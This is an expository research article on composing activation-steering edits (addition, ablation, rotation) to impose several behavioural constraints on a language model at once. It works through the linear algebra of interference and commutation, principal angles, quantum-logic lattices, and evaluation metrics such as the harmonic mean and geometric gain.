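# Combining activation interventions to impose several behavioural constraints on a language model

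## Steering a model toward several behaviours at once

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Activation steering methods change what the model writes by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while producing each token, without changing its trained weights. Most research deals with a single behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or answering in Spanish, but a deployed model usually has to meet several requirements in the same reply. An insurer in Germany, for example, might want its help-desk model to answer in German, be concise, and be cautious wherever the wording of a policy is unclear. An edit for each requirement may work by itself, yet the three may fail when combined. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, reviewed earlier attempts to combine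 edits and found reports of both destructive interference and mild success, but no study that isolated the cause.

The insurer could instead write its requirements into the prompt or fine-tune the model, which means training its weights further. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) call prompting brittle because two wordings with the same meaning can produce different behaviour. They also point out that covering every combination of N behaviours would take 2^N separate rounds of fine-tuning, or 1,024 for ten behaviours. Separately made edits that an operator switches on as needed would avoid this repeated training, if they still work when combined.

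### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which convert each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running total, one vector per token, is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the current position into probabilities for the next token.

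Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it, so an edit early in the stack can affect every layer that follows. The stream is a vector with hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, and different layers can keep information in different subspaces (lines, planes or higher-dimensional equivalents that pass through the origin). If German, concision and caution each had its own subspace, editing one would not change the other two, at least at the layer where the edit is made. But Elhage and colleagues estimate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the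 stream has dimensions, so many signals have to share the space.

### Making and applying a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction in activation space that makes a behaviour more or less likely when one adds it to the residual stream. The usual way to find one is difference in means. A researcher collects two sets of texts that differ in the behaviour, runs the model on both, records the residual stream at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other. For German, Kang and colleagues took 260 examples each in German and English from FLORES, a collection of translated texts, and recorded the activation at the last position before the model starts its reply. With μ for an average activation, the vector is

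v = μ(German) − μ(English).

The subtraction largely cancels what the two sets have in common, such as subject matter. They then divided v by its norm (its length), so that it has norm 1 and carries only a direction. For concision they used 540 pairs of prompts that were identical except for an added instruction such as "Be concise". In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) made a vector for caution from two opposed system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). One asked for hedging, several perspectives and open uncertainty, and the other asked for bold claims without disclaimers.

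The subtraction also keeps any other difference between the two sets. Kang and colleagues found that their language and conciseness vectors overlap slightly at late layers, and that the overlap is larger for languages that take more tokens to write. They suspect that part of the overlap reflects text length rather than a shared behaviour.

Applying a vector means choosing a layer and a strength. Kang and colleagues tried four layers and five strengths for each behaviour. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, they chose layer 6 and strength 4 for language, and layer 14 and strength 6 for conciseness. For the Qwen models, from Alibaba, they searched strengths ten times as large. With the German and conciseness vectors both active, the Llama model was asked how vaccination works and what herd immunity is. It answered, "Vakzine schützt vor Infektionen: - Kein Infektion: Kein Krankheit, keine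 Schmerzen." They list this among their successful examples, and the answer is short and in German, but it gets the gender of two nouns wrong and never mentions herd immunity.

### Three ways to edit an activation

Additive steering shifts the activation h by a fixed amount α along the direction v:

h′ = h + αv.

To stack three constraints at one layer, one adds α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour.

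Directional ablation removes the part of h that lies along v. For a v of norm 1,

h′ = h − (v·h)v,

where the dot product v·h measures how far h extends in the direction v. After the edit that extent is zero, whatever it was before. An insurer worried about overconfident answers could add a German vector and ablate an overconfidence vector in the same pass.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, treat addition and ablation as complementary tests. If adding a direction v induces a behaviour, v is sufficient for it, and if ablating v suppresses the behaviour, that is evidence that v is necessary. In the two models they studied, a single direction passed both tests for refusals that come from safety training. For refusals in general contexts, such as when the model is instructed to decline every request, even five directions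 did not give reliable control. A constraint may therefore not correspond to a single vector. Ablation extends to a subspace of several directions as h′ = h − Ph, where P projects the activation h onto that subspace.

Norm-preserving rotation turns h toward v without changing its norm. Let r be the norm of h, and let u be the unit vector that points along what remains of h after ablating v. Then

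h′ = r(γv + √(1−γ²) u),

where γ, between −1 and 1, is the cosine of the angle that h′ is to make with v. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, use this form to compare steering methods. A two-dimensional example shows how the edits differ. Take h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0):

| Edit | Result | Norm | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|
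| None | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.60 |
| Addition, α = 2 | (5, 4) | 6.4 | 0.78 |
| Ablation | (0, 4) | 4 | 0 |
| Rotation, γ = 0.8 | (4, 3) | 5 | 0.80 |

Addition changes both the angle and the norm of h, by amounts that depend on its starting value. The same α = 2 applied to (30, 40) would raise the cosine only from 0.60 to 0.62. When edits are stacked, an edit that lengthens the activation therefore reduces how far a later fixed-strength edit turns it.

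Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate within one fixed plane and leave the component of h outside that plane unchanged. They argue that direction is what matters, because current models rescale the activation to a standard size before each attention and feed-forward step. Aparin and Gaintseva tested that idea on seven models and four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Simple classifiers given only the direction of an activation recognised the concept about as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only the norm did little better than chance. But under strong rotation (γ = 0.7), raising the norm by 20 percent instead of keeping it fixed gave the lowest perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) in every split of the data. This was the largest increase they tried, so the best value may be higher.

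All three edits can be controlled by a gate, a function that sets the strength of an intervention from the current activation. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) train a gate of the form α = w·h + b for each behaviour and layer. Ghasemi and colleagues use max(0, −v·h), which needs no training and acts only where the activation points away from the desired behaviour. Other methods change the model's weights instead. Some add an adapter, a small set of trained weights, to a frozen model; LoRA, a common type, consists of low-rank matrices. Others use a task vector, which is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the model it started from.

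### What counts as reliable composition

Each constraint should hold about as well when combined with others as it does alone. Even then, the rate at which all of them hold together can be lower than any single rate. Suppose that German, concision and caution each succeed in 90 percent of replies when steered alone, and that their failures are independent. Without any interference, all three will succeed together in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, of replies. Interference means that a constraint holds less well, or too strongly, because another edit is active, so detecting it requires comparing each constraint's performance alone and in combination. Gurgurov and colleagues made this comparison and found that separately trained gates do not reliably keep their single-behaviour performance when combined.

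The result should also not depend on an arbitrary ordering of the constraints. Radevski and colleagues measure this dependence as order variance, which is the largest difference in accuracy between any two orderings of the same constraints, averaged over combinations. Their method places trained vectors, one per behaviour, after the prompt. When they simply concatenated these vectors in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, order variance was 25 percentage points for pairs of constraints and 56 points for triples. Edits to the residual stream can also be applied in different orders, and whether the order matters depends on their mathematical form.

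Steering should preserve behaviour that nobody meant to change. The insurer's model, for example, should still know what a deductible is. Gurgurov and colleagues gave steered models multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, and averaged the results over two Llama models. Unsteered, the models answered 70.7 percent correctly. One constant-strength intervention lowered this to 62.3 percent, and combining a language and a behaviour intervention at constant strength lowered it to 41.6 percent. Most of the loss therefore came from combining interventions. With jointly trained gates, the combination scored 63.9 percent, so imposing both constraints does not inherently cause such a large loss.

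Finally, all this should hold for combinations the developer did not prepare for, and for more than two constraints. Radevski and colleagues tested fifteen behaviours that a program can check, such as languages, word counts and capitalisation. They excluded four, including German, when training their composition method, and scored every method separately on combinations with and without those four. Merged LoRA adapters met both constraints in 81.5 percent of replies on familiar pairs and 44.8 percent on held-out pairs, and met all three in 17.6 percent on held-out triples. Some of the drop occurs because the held-out combinations are harder. For instance, German capitalises all its nouns, which conflicts with a demand for title case. The success rate for plain written instructions, which involve no training on particular pairs, also fell, from 90.7 to 71.8 percent. This drop is about half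 that of the adapters and gives a rough estimate of the effect of difficulty.

### Why an average score misleads

Each constraint needs its own measure. Kang and colleagues count a reply as German if a language classifier gives German a probability above 95 percent, and they score concision by how much shorter the reply is than the unsteered one. A one-word reply in German would score very well on both measures, so they also score whether the reply is relevant and coherent. Ghasemi and colleagues have a second language model rate caution from 0 to 10.

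Averaging such scores can hide failure on one constraint. If a model scores 0.9 for German and 0.1 for caution, the arithmetic mean is 0.5, the same as if it scored 0.5 on both. The harmonic mean, the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, is 2 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.1) = 0.18. One low score reduces it sharply, and a score of zero makes it zero. Both Kang and colleagues and Gurgurov and colleagues use it as their main measure for this reason.

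The harmonic mean can be well above zero even when no reply meets every constraint, if researchers average each measure over all replies before combining them, as Kang and colleagues do. Suppose the replies should be short and in German, but half are German and long, and the other half are English and very short. Language and concision each score about 0.5, and so does their harmonic mean. Radevski and colleagues count only the replies that satisfy every constraint at once, which would give a score of zero here.

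The harmonic mean also gives credit for what the model did anyway. A model that hedges by habit scores well on caution with no steering at all. Ghasemi and colleagues therefore work from the change in each score, Δ = steered − unsteered, and define geometric gain over K attributes as

± exp( (1/K) Σ ln(|Δₖ| + ε) ),

with a plus sign if every Δₖ is above zero and a minus sign otherwise. The constant ε is tiny and only prevents taking the logarithm of zero. Improvements of 4 points in concision and 1 in caution give a geometric gain of +2. If caution instead falls by 1 point, the result is −2, although the average change is still +1.5.

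In their experiments, adding vectors for three tones at once, from a set of five that includes cautious and concise, raised the mean rating in Llama-3.2-3B from 5.22 to 5.49 out of 10, but the geometric gain was −0.13. The same pattern appeared in both of the other models they tested.

Negative values of geometric gain are hard to rank because the formula uses absolute changes. Changes of +9 and −1 give −3, while +1 and −1 give −1, so a larger improvement in one attribute lowers the score. Small positive values also need care when they are averages over many combinations. On the same three-tone task, Ghasemi and colleagues' rotation method, ORBIT, had a geometric gain of +0.02, yet the change in its weakest tone was slightly negative.

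## When two interventions commute, cancel or interfere

Two interventions commute if applying them in either order gives the same result. This is convenient because someone who switches on interventions for German, concision and caution does not have to decide which to apply first. But interventions that commute can still interfere with each other, as in additive steering.

### Adding two vectors

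Let a and b be steering vectors of norm 1, added at the same layer with strengths α and β. The result is h + αa + βb whichever goes first, so additions always commute. The distance the activation moves along a is the dot product of the whole edit with a:

a·(αa + βb) = α + β(a·b).

For unit vectors a and b, a·b is the cosine of the angle between them. Unless they are perpendicular, adding b also moves the activation along a or against it.

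Ghasemi and colleagues measured these cosines for their tone vectors at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B. The cosine was −0.45 between concise and expert, and 0.46 between casual and empathetic. With both strengths set to 1, concise and expert partly cancel, and each gets 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 of its intended push. Casual and empathetic reinforce each other, and each gets 1.46 times its intended push. Strengths tuned separately would therefore be too weak for the first pair and too strong for the second.

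Vectors of unequal length make this worse. In the same model, the longest of Ghasemi and colleagues' personality-trait vectors at layer 7 was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. Adding those two without rescaling them would reverse the push along the shorter one if their cosine were below −0.36. Scaling every vector to norm 1, as Kang and colleagues do, prevents this reversal, but the vectors still overlap.

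One can correct for the overlap by choosing different strengths. The Gram matrix G of a set of vectors has the dot product vᵢ·vⱼ in row i and column j. If x is the list of strengths, the resulting pushes are Gx, so to get a desired list of pushes p one solves Gx = p. For concise and expert, with a push of 1 wanted along each, the equations are

x₁ − 0.45x₂ = 1 and −0.45x₁ + x₂ = 1,

and both strengths come out at 1/0.55 = 1.82.

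Correcting the sum makes the edit larger, raising its norm from 1.05 to 1.91. For a general cosine c, the corrected sum has norm √(2/(1+c)), which is 4.5 at c = −0.9 and 14 at c = −0.99, and grows without bound as c approaches −1. No smaller edit gives a push of 1 along both a and b, because any vector that does so equals the corrected sum plus a component perpendicular to both, which cannot shorten it.

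Larger edits can make a model's replies less coherent. Ghasemi and colleagues varied the strength of summed vectors for pairs of traits in Qwen-2.5-7B. At one point in their sweep, doubling the strength cut the rated coherence of the replies from 90.1 to 45.8 out of 100 and slightly weakened the traits.

The problem also grows with the number of constraints. Suppose three unit vectors have a cosine of −0.45 with one another. With any two active, each keeps 55 percent of its push, but with all three active, each keeps only 1 − 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.1, or 10 percent. Restoring the full push requires a strength of 10 for each vector, which gives a combined edit of norm about 5.5.

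### Making the vectors perpendicular first

Another common way to deal with overlap is Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation. It keeps the first vector as it is, subtracts from the second its component along the first, and rescales what remains to norm 1:

b′ = (b − (a·b)a) / ‖b − (a·b)a‖.

Adding b′ no longer moves the activation along a, but adding a still moves it along b, so the outcome depends on which vector comes first. The table compares the options for the concise and expert vectors, which have a cosine of −0.45.

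| Method | Push along concise | Push along expert | Norm of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Gram–Schmidt, concise first | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.41 |
| Gram–Schmidt, expert first | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Gram matrix correction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.91 |

The first vector gets exactly its intended push, and the second gets less than it would from plain addition. With more vectors, the later ones change more. For three vectors with pairwise cosines of −0.45, the first is unchanged, the second has a cosine of 0.89 with its original direction, and the third only 0.51. The final additions commute, but preparing the vectors this way ranks the constraints. That may suit an insurer for whom caution matters more than tone, but it should be a deliberate choice. The Gram matrix correction gives the same result in any order.

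### Ablating two directions

In matrix form, ablating a turns h into (I − P)h, where I is the identity and P = aaᵀ is the projection onto the line through a. Let Q = bbᵀ be the projection for b. The difference between the two orders of ablation is

(I − P)(I − Q) − (I − Q)(I − P) = PQ − QP = (a·b)(abᵀ − baᵀ).

The commutator of the two projections, PQ − QP, is zero if a and b are perpendicular (a·b = 0) or lie on the same line (abᵀ = baᵀ). Otherwise, the order of ablation matters.

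In axes where a = (1, 0) and b = (cos θ, sin θ), the matrix abᵀ − baᵀ has rows (0, sin θ) and (−sin θ, 0). It turns any vector in the plane by 90 degrees and multiplies its length by |sin θ|. The commutator is cos θ times this matrix, so its norm is |sin θ cos θ|, or ½|sin 2θ|, the form given by Loring (2013) in *Principal angles and approximation for quaternionic projections*. The norm's maximum is ½, at 45 degrees.

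The sign of the cosine does not affect the norm of the commutator here. The norm is 0.40 for concise and expert and 0.41 for casual and empathetic, although plain addition has opposite effects on the two pairs.

The problem appears in a small example where h = (1, 1), a = (1, 0), and b is the unit vector at 60 degrees to a, approximately (0.5, 0.87).

| Order | After the first ablation | After the second |
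|---|---|---|
| a, then b | (0, 1) | (−0.43, 0.25) |
| b, then a | (0.32, −0.18) | (0, −0.18) |

In the first row, ablating a sets the first coordinate to zero, and ablating b then moves it to −0.43. In the second row, ablating b removes the component along b, and ablating a then reintroduces a component of −0.16. In either order, the second ablation holds exactly but partly undoes the first.

Subtracting both components at once, each calculated from the original h, removes the dependence on order but gives (−0.68, −0.18), which is further from zero along a than the result of either sequence. The component of h along b includes part of its component along a, so this method subtracts that part twice.

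One repair is to repeat the cycle. Von Neumann proved that projecting alternately onto two subspaces converges to the projection onto their intersection, which for two ablations is the set of vectors perpendicular to both a and b. After a first pass of ablating a and then b, the remaining error is perpendicular to b. Ablating a again multiplies the error's length by |cos θ|, and ablating b again does the same, so each further cycle multiplies it by cos²θ. In the example, cos²θ is 0.25, so the second pass reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.125.

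*Characterizing Arbitrarily Slow Convergence in the Method of Alternating Projections* (Bauschke, Deutsch and Hundal, 2007) cites a result of Kayalar and Weinert that the largest possible error after n cycles is exactly |cos θ|²ⁿ⁻¹ times the norm of h. For directions 10 degrees apart, it takes about 150 cycles to bring the error below 1 percent of that norm.

The quicker repair is to remove the span of a and b, the plane containing both, in a single step. Wang and colleagues write the required projection as

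P = Vᵀ(VVᵀ)†V,

where the rows of V are the directions to remove. The product VVᵀ is the Gram matrix again, and † marks the pseudoinverse, a form of inverse that still exists when some of the directions are redundant. In the example, this amounts to subtracting 0.42a + 1.15b, which leaves (0, 0). If h had a third coordinate, it would stay as it was.

Joint removal has a weakness when the two directions are nearly parallel. It projects out their whole span, so it completely removes both the direction they share and the direction of the small difference between them. That difference may be mostly sampling error from the texts used to find the two directions.

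### Subspaces and principal angles

A constraint may need several directions, so P and Q may project onto subspaces A and B of any dimension. They commute under a similar condition, that every vector in A is the sum of a part that also lies in B and a part in A that is perpendicular to B. To see why this is necessary, suppose PQ = QP and take any vector x in A. Since Px = x, Qx = QPx = PQx, which lies in A. So Qx lies in both subspaces, and the remainder, x − Qx, lies in A and is perpendicular to B. Conversely, if A splits in this way, a single set of perpendicular axes can describe both subspaces. Each projection keeps some axes and deletes the others, so the order makes no difference.

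Principal angles measure how far two subspaces are from this arrangement. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a unit vector in A and a unit vector in B (Moreira, Marinho and colleagues, 2026, *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings*). Each later angle is the smallest among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, until the smaller subspace runs out of dimensions. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning A, and the columns of V are the same for B, then the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the angles. According to *On angles, projections and iterations* (2020), any quantity that stays the same when both subspaces rotate together depends only on these angles.

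A theorem of Halmos reduces the problem to pairs of lines. *On Kahn's flow conjecture* (2026) proves it for real spaces. Apart from the directions on which the two projections commute, the space splits into mutually perpendicular planes, each containing one line from A and one from B, separated by a principal angle. Neither projection moves a vector out of its plane, so the calculation for two lines applies in each plane separately. The commutator's norm is the largest value of sin θ cos θ over all the principal angles. Shabtai (2021), in *On polynomials in spectral projections of spin operators*, confirms that this norm never exceeds ½ in any number of dimensions.

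Ablation projects onto the subspaces perpendicular to A and to B, rather than onto A and B themselves, but *Spectral gaps and slow modes of Pauli rotations and random quantum circuits* (2026) shows that the perpendicular subspaces have the same cosines in each of these planes. Alternating ablations therefore converge at a rate set by the smallest nonzero principal angle. An angle of zero does not slow convergence, because both ablations then remove the same direction. Halperin showed that cycling through three or more subspaces also converges, but *The rate of convergence in the method of alternating projections* (2010) notes that the rate is well understood only for two.

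A single overlap score can fail to show whether two ablations commute. Moreira and colleagues measure the similarity of two subspaces by the sum of cos²θ over the principal angles. Two planes with principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees score 1, as do two planes with both angles at 45 degrees. The ablations commute exactly for the first pair but have the largest possible commutator for the second.

Large subspaces can also fail to commute by chance. For two random subspaces that each fill 5 percent of a large complex space, Shabtai finds commutator norms concentrated near 0.39. The same formula gives about 0.06 if each fills 0.1 percent, or four directions in a stream of 4,000 dimensions. Unrelated constraints should therefore nearly commute if each takes up a few directions, but not if each takes up hundreds.

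### Mixing different kinds of edit

Suppose an operator adds βb and ablates a at the same layer. Ablating first and adding second gives

(I − P)h + βb,

while adding first and ablating second gives

(I − P)h + βb − β(a·b)a.

The results of the two orders differ by β(a·b)a. If the addition comes last, the activation gets the full push of β along b, but it also has a component of β(a·b) along a, the direction that was supposed to be ablated. If the ablation comes last, the component along a is zero, but the push along b shrinks from β to β(1 − (a·b)²).

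If expert is ablated before concise is added at strength 1, a component of −0.45 remains along expert. Ablating last removes that component but reduces the push for concision to 0.80. If the ablation is a hard requirement, it should come last. Ghasemi and colleagues face a related choice in ORBIT, and apply its optional additive step after the rotation so that one attribute's shift does not disturb another's rotation.

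Rotations toward different vectors generally do not commute either, and Ghasemi and colleagues tested how their order affects behaviour. They rotated activations in Llama-3.2-3B toward empathy and sycophancy, one after the other. The unsteered model's replies scored 6.75 out of 10 for empathy and 1.94 for sycophancy. Rotating for empathy first gave 6.75 and 1.88, and rotating for sycophancy first gave 7.31 and 2.00. They conclude that the attribute applied last dominates.

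Their other results do not fit that rule well. When they combined concise and expert, rotating for concise last left the concision score at its unsteered value of 5.75, while rotating for it first raised the score to 6.00. In a Gram–Schmidt-like variant, which keeps only the part of the second update that is perpendicular to the first attribute's plane, empathy scored higher when it came first (7.56 against 7.25). All of these scores are multiples of 1/16, which suggests an average over about 16 replies, so differences of this size may be noise. The algebra guarantees that the activations depend on the order, but these scores are too coarse to establish a rule for how order affects behaviour.

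Gates can make even additions depend on order. Suppose the gate is ORBIT's, max(0, −v·h), and h has a component of −1 along both the concise and expert directions. If concise is added first, its strength is 1. The cosine between the two directions is −0.45, so this addition moves the component along expert from −1 to −1.45, and expert is added with a strength of 1.45. Reversing the order swaps the two strengths. Calculating every gate from the unedited activation, as ORBIT does, avoids the problem.

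### Interaction in later layers

So far the arithmetic has stopped at the layer where the edits happen, but the reply depends on everything the model computes afterwards. Let f(h) be some number that results from the activation h, such as the log-probability of a German word or a classifier's score for caution. From here on, let a and b stand for whole edits, with their strengths included. The interaction term is

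f(h + a + b) − f(h + a) − f(h + b) + f(h).

The interaction between two edits is zero if their combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects. A researcher can measure it by running the model four times, once with neither edit, once with each edit alone, and once with both.

Let g be the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives of f at h. For small edits, adding a changes f by about g·a + ½aᵀHa, and similar expressions hold for b and for a + b. Substituting these into the interaction term leaves about aᵀHb.

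This quantity need not be related to a·b. Suppose f(h) = h₁h₂, the product of two coordinates. The edits (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but starting from h = (0, 0), neither changes f alone and together they raise it by 1. If f is linear, H is zero, so the effects of even parallel edits add exactly.

If f measures concision and g is its gradient, adding the expert vector b changes f by g·b to first order. The Gram matrix correction uses the overlap a·b instead, which is a reliable substitute only if g points along the concise vector a. The direction that separates concise from verbose texts would then also be the one to which the model's concision is most sensitive, which difference in means does not guarantee.

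Two papers are relevant to whether this description fits language models. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effect of a steering vector v on the model's outputs as approximately αJv, where J is a matrix of first derivatives. Under this approximation, the effects of two vectors add. The paper uses it only near a reference point, because attention, feed-forward steps and normalisation make the full map nonlinear. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) observes that a loss measuring the target behaviour is a smooth function of the steering vector when the model's weights are frozen, so its second derivatives are well defined. It attributes most of the curvature to the layers after the edit rather than to the behaviour being measured. If that is right, two edits that interact strongly on one measure may well do so on others.

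Normalisation alone is enough to make perpendicular edits interact. Because of the rescaling before each attention and feed-forward step, what that step receives from a is roughly a's length as a share of the whole. Let h, a and b be mutually perpendicular, with norm 10 for h and 8 for each edit. With a alone, its share is

8 / √(10² + 8²) = 0.62.

With b added as well, it is

8 / √(10² + 8² + 8²) = 0.53.

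The edit for b has weakened the edit for a by 15 percent, although their cosine is zero. Raising both strengths from 8 to 13.3 would bring each share back to 0.62. With three perpendicular edits of equal size, no strength would bring each share to 0.62, because the squares of the shares cannot sum to more than 1, so each share must stay below 0.58.

The approximation aᵀHb misses this effect completely because the second derivative of a's share with respect to the two edits is zero at the unedited h. The whole loss comes from higher-order terms, which are negligible for small edits but not for edits almost as long as h. For edits that large, measuring the interaction directly is safer than estimating it from derivatives.

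### Edits at different layers

When the edits are at different layers, the model's computation fixes their order. In Kang and colleagues' Llama model, for instance, the language edit at layer 6 always runs before the conciseness edit at layer 14. Swapping their layers would make a different pair of edits. The remaining question is whether their effects add, which the interaction term measures as before.

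The angle between the two original vectors means less when they are added at different layers. Suppose the language vector a is added at layer 6 and the conciseness vector b at layer 14. Let F be the computation that turns the layer 6 activation h into the layer 14 activation. Adding a then changes the layer 14 activation by F(h + a) − F(h), which may point in a different direction from a and varies with the text. The overlap that matters at layer 14 is between this change and b.

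Applying all the interventions at one layer does not avoid overlap. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the same two tone vectors changes with depth, and that some pairs go from nearly perpendicular to strongly opposed. How the vectors interfere therefore depends on the layer chosen.

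## Constraints as subspaces: what "and", "or" and "not" mean

Ablating a direction forces the activation h into the subspace of vectors perpendicular to that direction. This enforces a statement about h, such as "h has nothing along the overconfidence vector", and stacking ablations is an attempt to make several such statements true at once. Statements about subspaces have their own versions of "and", "or" and "not". These follow most of the rules of everyday logic, but the distributive law can fail, depending on which constraints commute.

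The algebra comes from quantum mechanics. Birkhoff and von Neumann (1936), in *The Logic of Quantum Mechanics*, started from the fact that an experimenter cannot make most pairs of measurements on a quantum system at the same time. They proposed that each testable statement about a system corresponds to a subspace of a vector space. The mathematics does not depend on the physics. Higuchi (2026), in *Three Fixed-Dimension Satisfiability Semantics for Quantum Logic*, defines the three operations for any space with finitely many real or complex coordinates, which includes the residual stream:

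- "A and B", written A ∧ B, is the intersection, the vectors that lie in both subspaces.
- "A or B", written A ∨ B, is the joint span, all sums of a vector from A and a vector from B.
- "Not A", written A⊥, is the orthogonal complement, all vectors perpendicular to A.

Only "and" means the same as it does for ordinary sets. The "or" of two different lines is the whole plane containing them. Their union alone is not a subspace, because adding a vector on one line to a vector on the other usually gives a vector on neither. "Not" is narrower than it is for sets, since it excludes vectors that are outside A but not perpendicular to it. An activation can therefore satisfy an "or" without satisfying either part of it. For example, if A is the horizontal axis of a plane, the vector (1, 1) is in A ∨ A⊥, which is the whole plane, but in neither A nor A⊥.

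### Where ordinary logic fails and when it returns

In everyday logic, "A and (B or C)" means the same as "(A and B) or (A and C)". This distributive law can fail for subspaces, even for three lines in a plane. In Higuchi's example, B is the horizontal axis, C is the vertical axis, and A is the diagonal through (1, 1). B ∨ C is the whole plane, so A ∧ (B ∨ C) is A. But A meets each axis only at the origin, so (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C) contains only the zero vector.

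The law does hold if the projections P, Q and R onto the three subspaces all commute. In that case "and" corresponds to multiplying projections, and "or" turns Q and R into Q + R − QR. The left side of the law becomes

P(Q + R − QR) = PQ + PR − PQR.

The right side becomes PQ + PR − (PQ)(PR), and the last term is PQR again, because the projections commute and applying P twice is the same as applying it once.

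Subspaces that do not commute still obey a weaker rule, the orthomodular law. Emori, Iriki and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Logic as the Logic of Contexts*, state it as follows. If A lies inside C, then

C = A ∨ (A⊥ ∧ C).

When one subspace contains another, one can rebuild the larger from the smaller and the part of the larger that is perpendicular to the smaller. Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation relies on the same fact. An orthomodular lattice is an algebra of "and", "or" and "not" in which this law holds but the distributive law may not.

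In finite dimensions a stronger rule holds too, the modular law. If A lies inside C, then for every B

A ∨ (B ∧ C) = (A ∨ B) ∧ C,

and the orthomodular law is the special case in which B is A⊥. To prove it, take a vector x on the right side and write it as a + b, with a in A and b in B. Both x and a lie in C, so b does as well, which puts x on the left side. The converse is immediate. In infinite dimensions the proof breaks down, because "or" must also include limits of sums. Rédei (2007), in *The birth of quantum logic*, uses von Neumann's letters to reconstruct why he and Birkhoff rejected the infinite-dimensional version as their quantum logic. A residual stream has finitely many dimensions, so this problem does not arise, and a useful counting rule holds:

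dim(A ∨ B) + dim(A ∧ B) = dim A + dim B.

The lattice also has its own definition of commuting. A commutes with B if

A = (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ B⊥),

which is the previous section's condition for commuting projections in lattice notation. The diagonal fails it with either axis, because both intersections contain only zero.

David Foulis and, independently, Holland (1964), in *Distributivity and perspectivity in orthomodular lattices*, found a commutation condition that restores the distributive law. In the form given by *Foulis-Holland theorem for implicative-orthomodular lattices* (2024), three elements obey the law if at least one of them commutes with the other two. Metamath's *Theorem fh1i* (2004) is a formal proof of half of this result for subspaces. In the example above, the two axes commute with each other but the diagonal commutes with neither, so no line commutes with both of the others.

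For larger sets, *On generating distributive sublattices of orthomodular lattices* (Greechie, 1977) shows that the distributive law holds for everything built from the constraints with "and" and "or" if, among any three constraints, one commutes with the other two. In other words, no constraint may belong to two non-commuting pairs. A set of ten constraints could meet this condition with five non-commuting pairs, provided no two pairs share a constraint.

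The result does not extend to formulas with "not". If A and B do not commute, then A ∧ (B ∨ B⊥) is all of A, but (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ B⊥) is a smaller subspace. An operator who wants to combine constraints freely with "and", "or" and "not" needs every pair to commute. Emori and colleagues report that two commuting elements generate at most 16 distinct combinations, while two that do not commute can generate as many as 96.

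### What a joint ablation should do

Suppose an operator wants h to have nothing in A and nothing in B. The allowed activations form the subspace A⊥ ∧ B⊥. A vector perpendicular to everything in A and everything in B is also perpendicular to every sum of the two, so

A⊥ ∧ B⊥ = (A ∨ B)⊥.

The correct joint ablation therefore removes the whole joint span, which is what the single-step method in the previous section does.

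Ablating subspaces A and B in sequence applies the product (I − P)(I − Q), where P and Q are the orthogonal projections onto A and B. This product equals the joint ablation if and only if P and Q commute. The joint ablation is an orthogonal projection, so its matrix is symmetric. If the product equals it, the product must also equal its own transpose, (I − Q)(I − P), so P and Q commute. Conversely, Higuchi proves that the product of two commuting projections is the projection onto the intersection of their ranges, which here is the joint ablation.

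Lehmann (2024), in *Projection-algebras and Quantum Logic*, treats the sequence of projections as its own logical operation, an "and" that depends on order and matches the intersection exactly when the two subspaces commute. For example, projecting the diagonal onto the horizontal axis gives the entire horizontal axis, although the two lines share only zero, so the result satisfies the later condition but no longer reflects the earlier one.

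Lehmann prefers this version because, if two measurements do not commute, no experiment seems able to establish that a physical system's state lies in the intersection. Language models do not have this restriction, because a program can read the whole activation and project it onto the intersection in one step. Ablating in sequence therefore introduces an avoidable dependence on order.

### Prohibitions and requirements

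A prohibition requires the activation h to have no component along certain directions. If the residual stream has d dimensions, forbidding k directions leaves a subspace of at least d − k dimensions, and more if some directions are redundant. In a stream of 4,000 dimensions, ten constraints that forbid five directions each leave at least 3,950. Prohibitions can therefore always be satisfied together, whatever the angles between them, and a modest number of them leaves nearly all the dimensions free.

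A strict requirement is that h must lie in a given subspace. If h must lie in both A and B, which have m and n dimensions, the counting rule leaves m + n − dim(A ∨ B) dimensions, where A ∨ B is their joint span. Unrelated subspaces overlap as little as possible, so if m + n is no more than d, their joint span has m + n dimensions and no dimensions are left. For example, two unrelated 50-dimensional subspaces of a 4,000-dimensional stream share only the zero vector, so an activation that meets both requirements must be zero and carries no information.

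Both results come from counting dimensions. A requirement to lie within 50 dimensions prohibits the other 3,950, so two such requirements prohibit 7,900 in total, far more than the stream's 4,000. The subspaces for real concepts may be related, in which case they can share more dimensions than this count implies.

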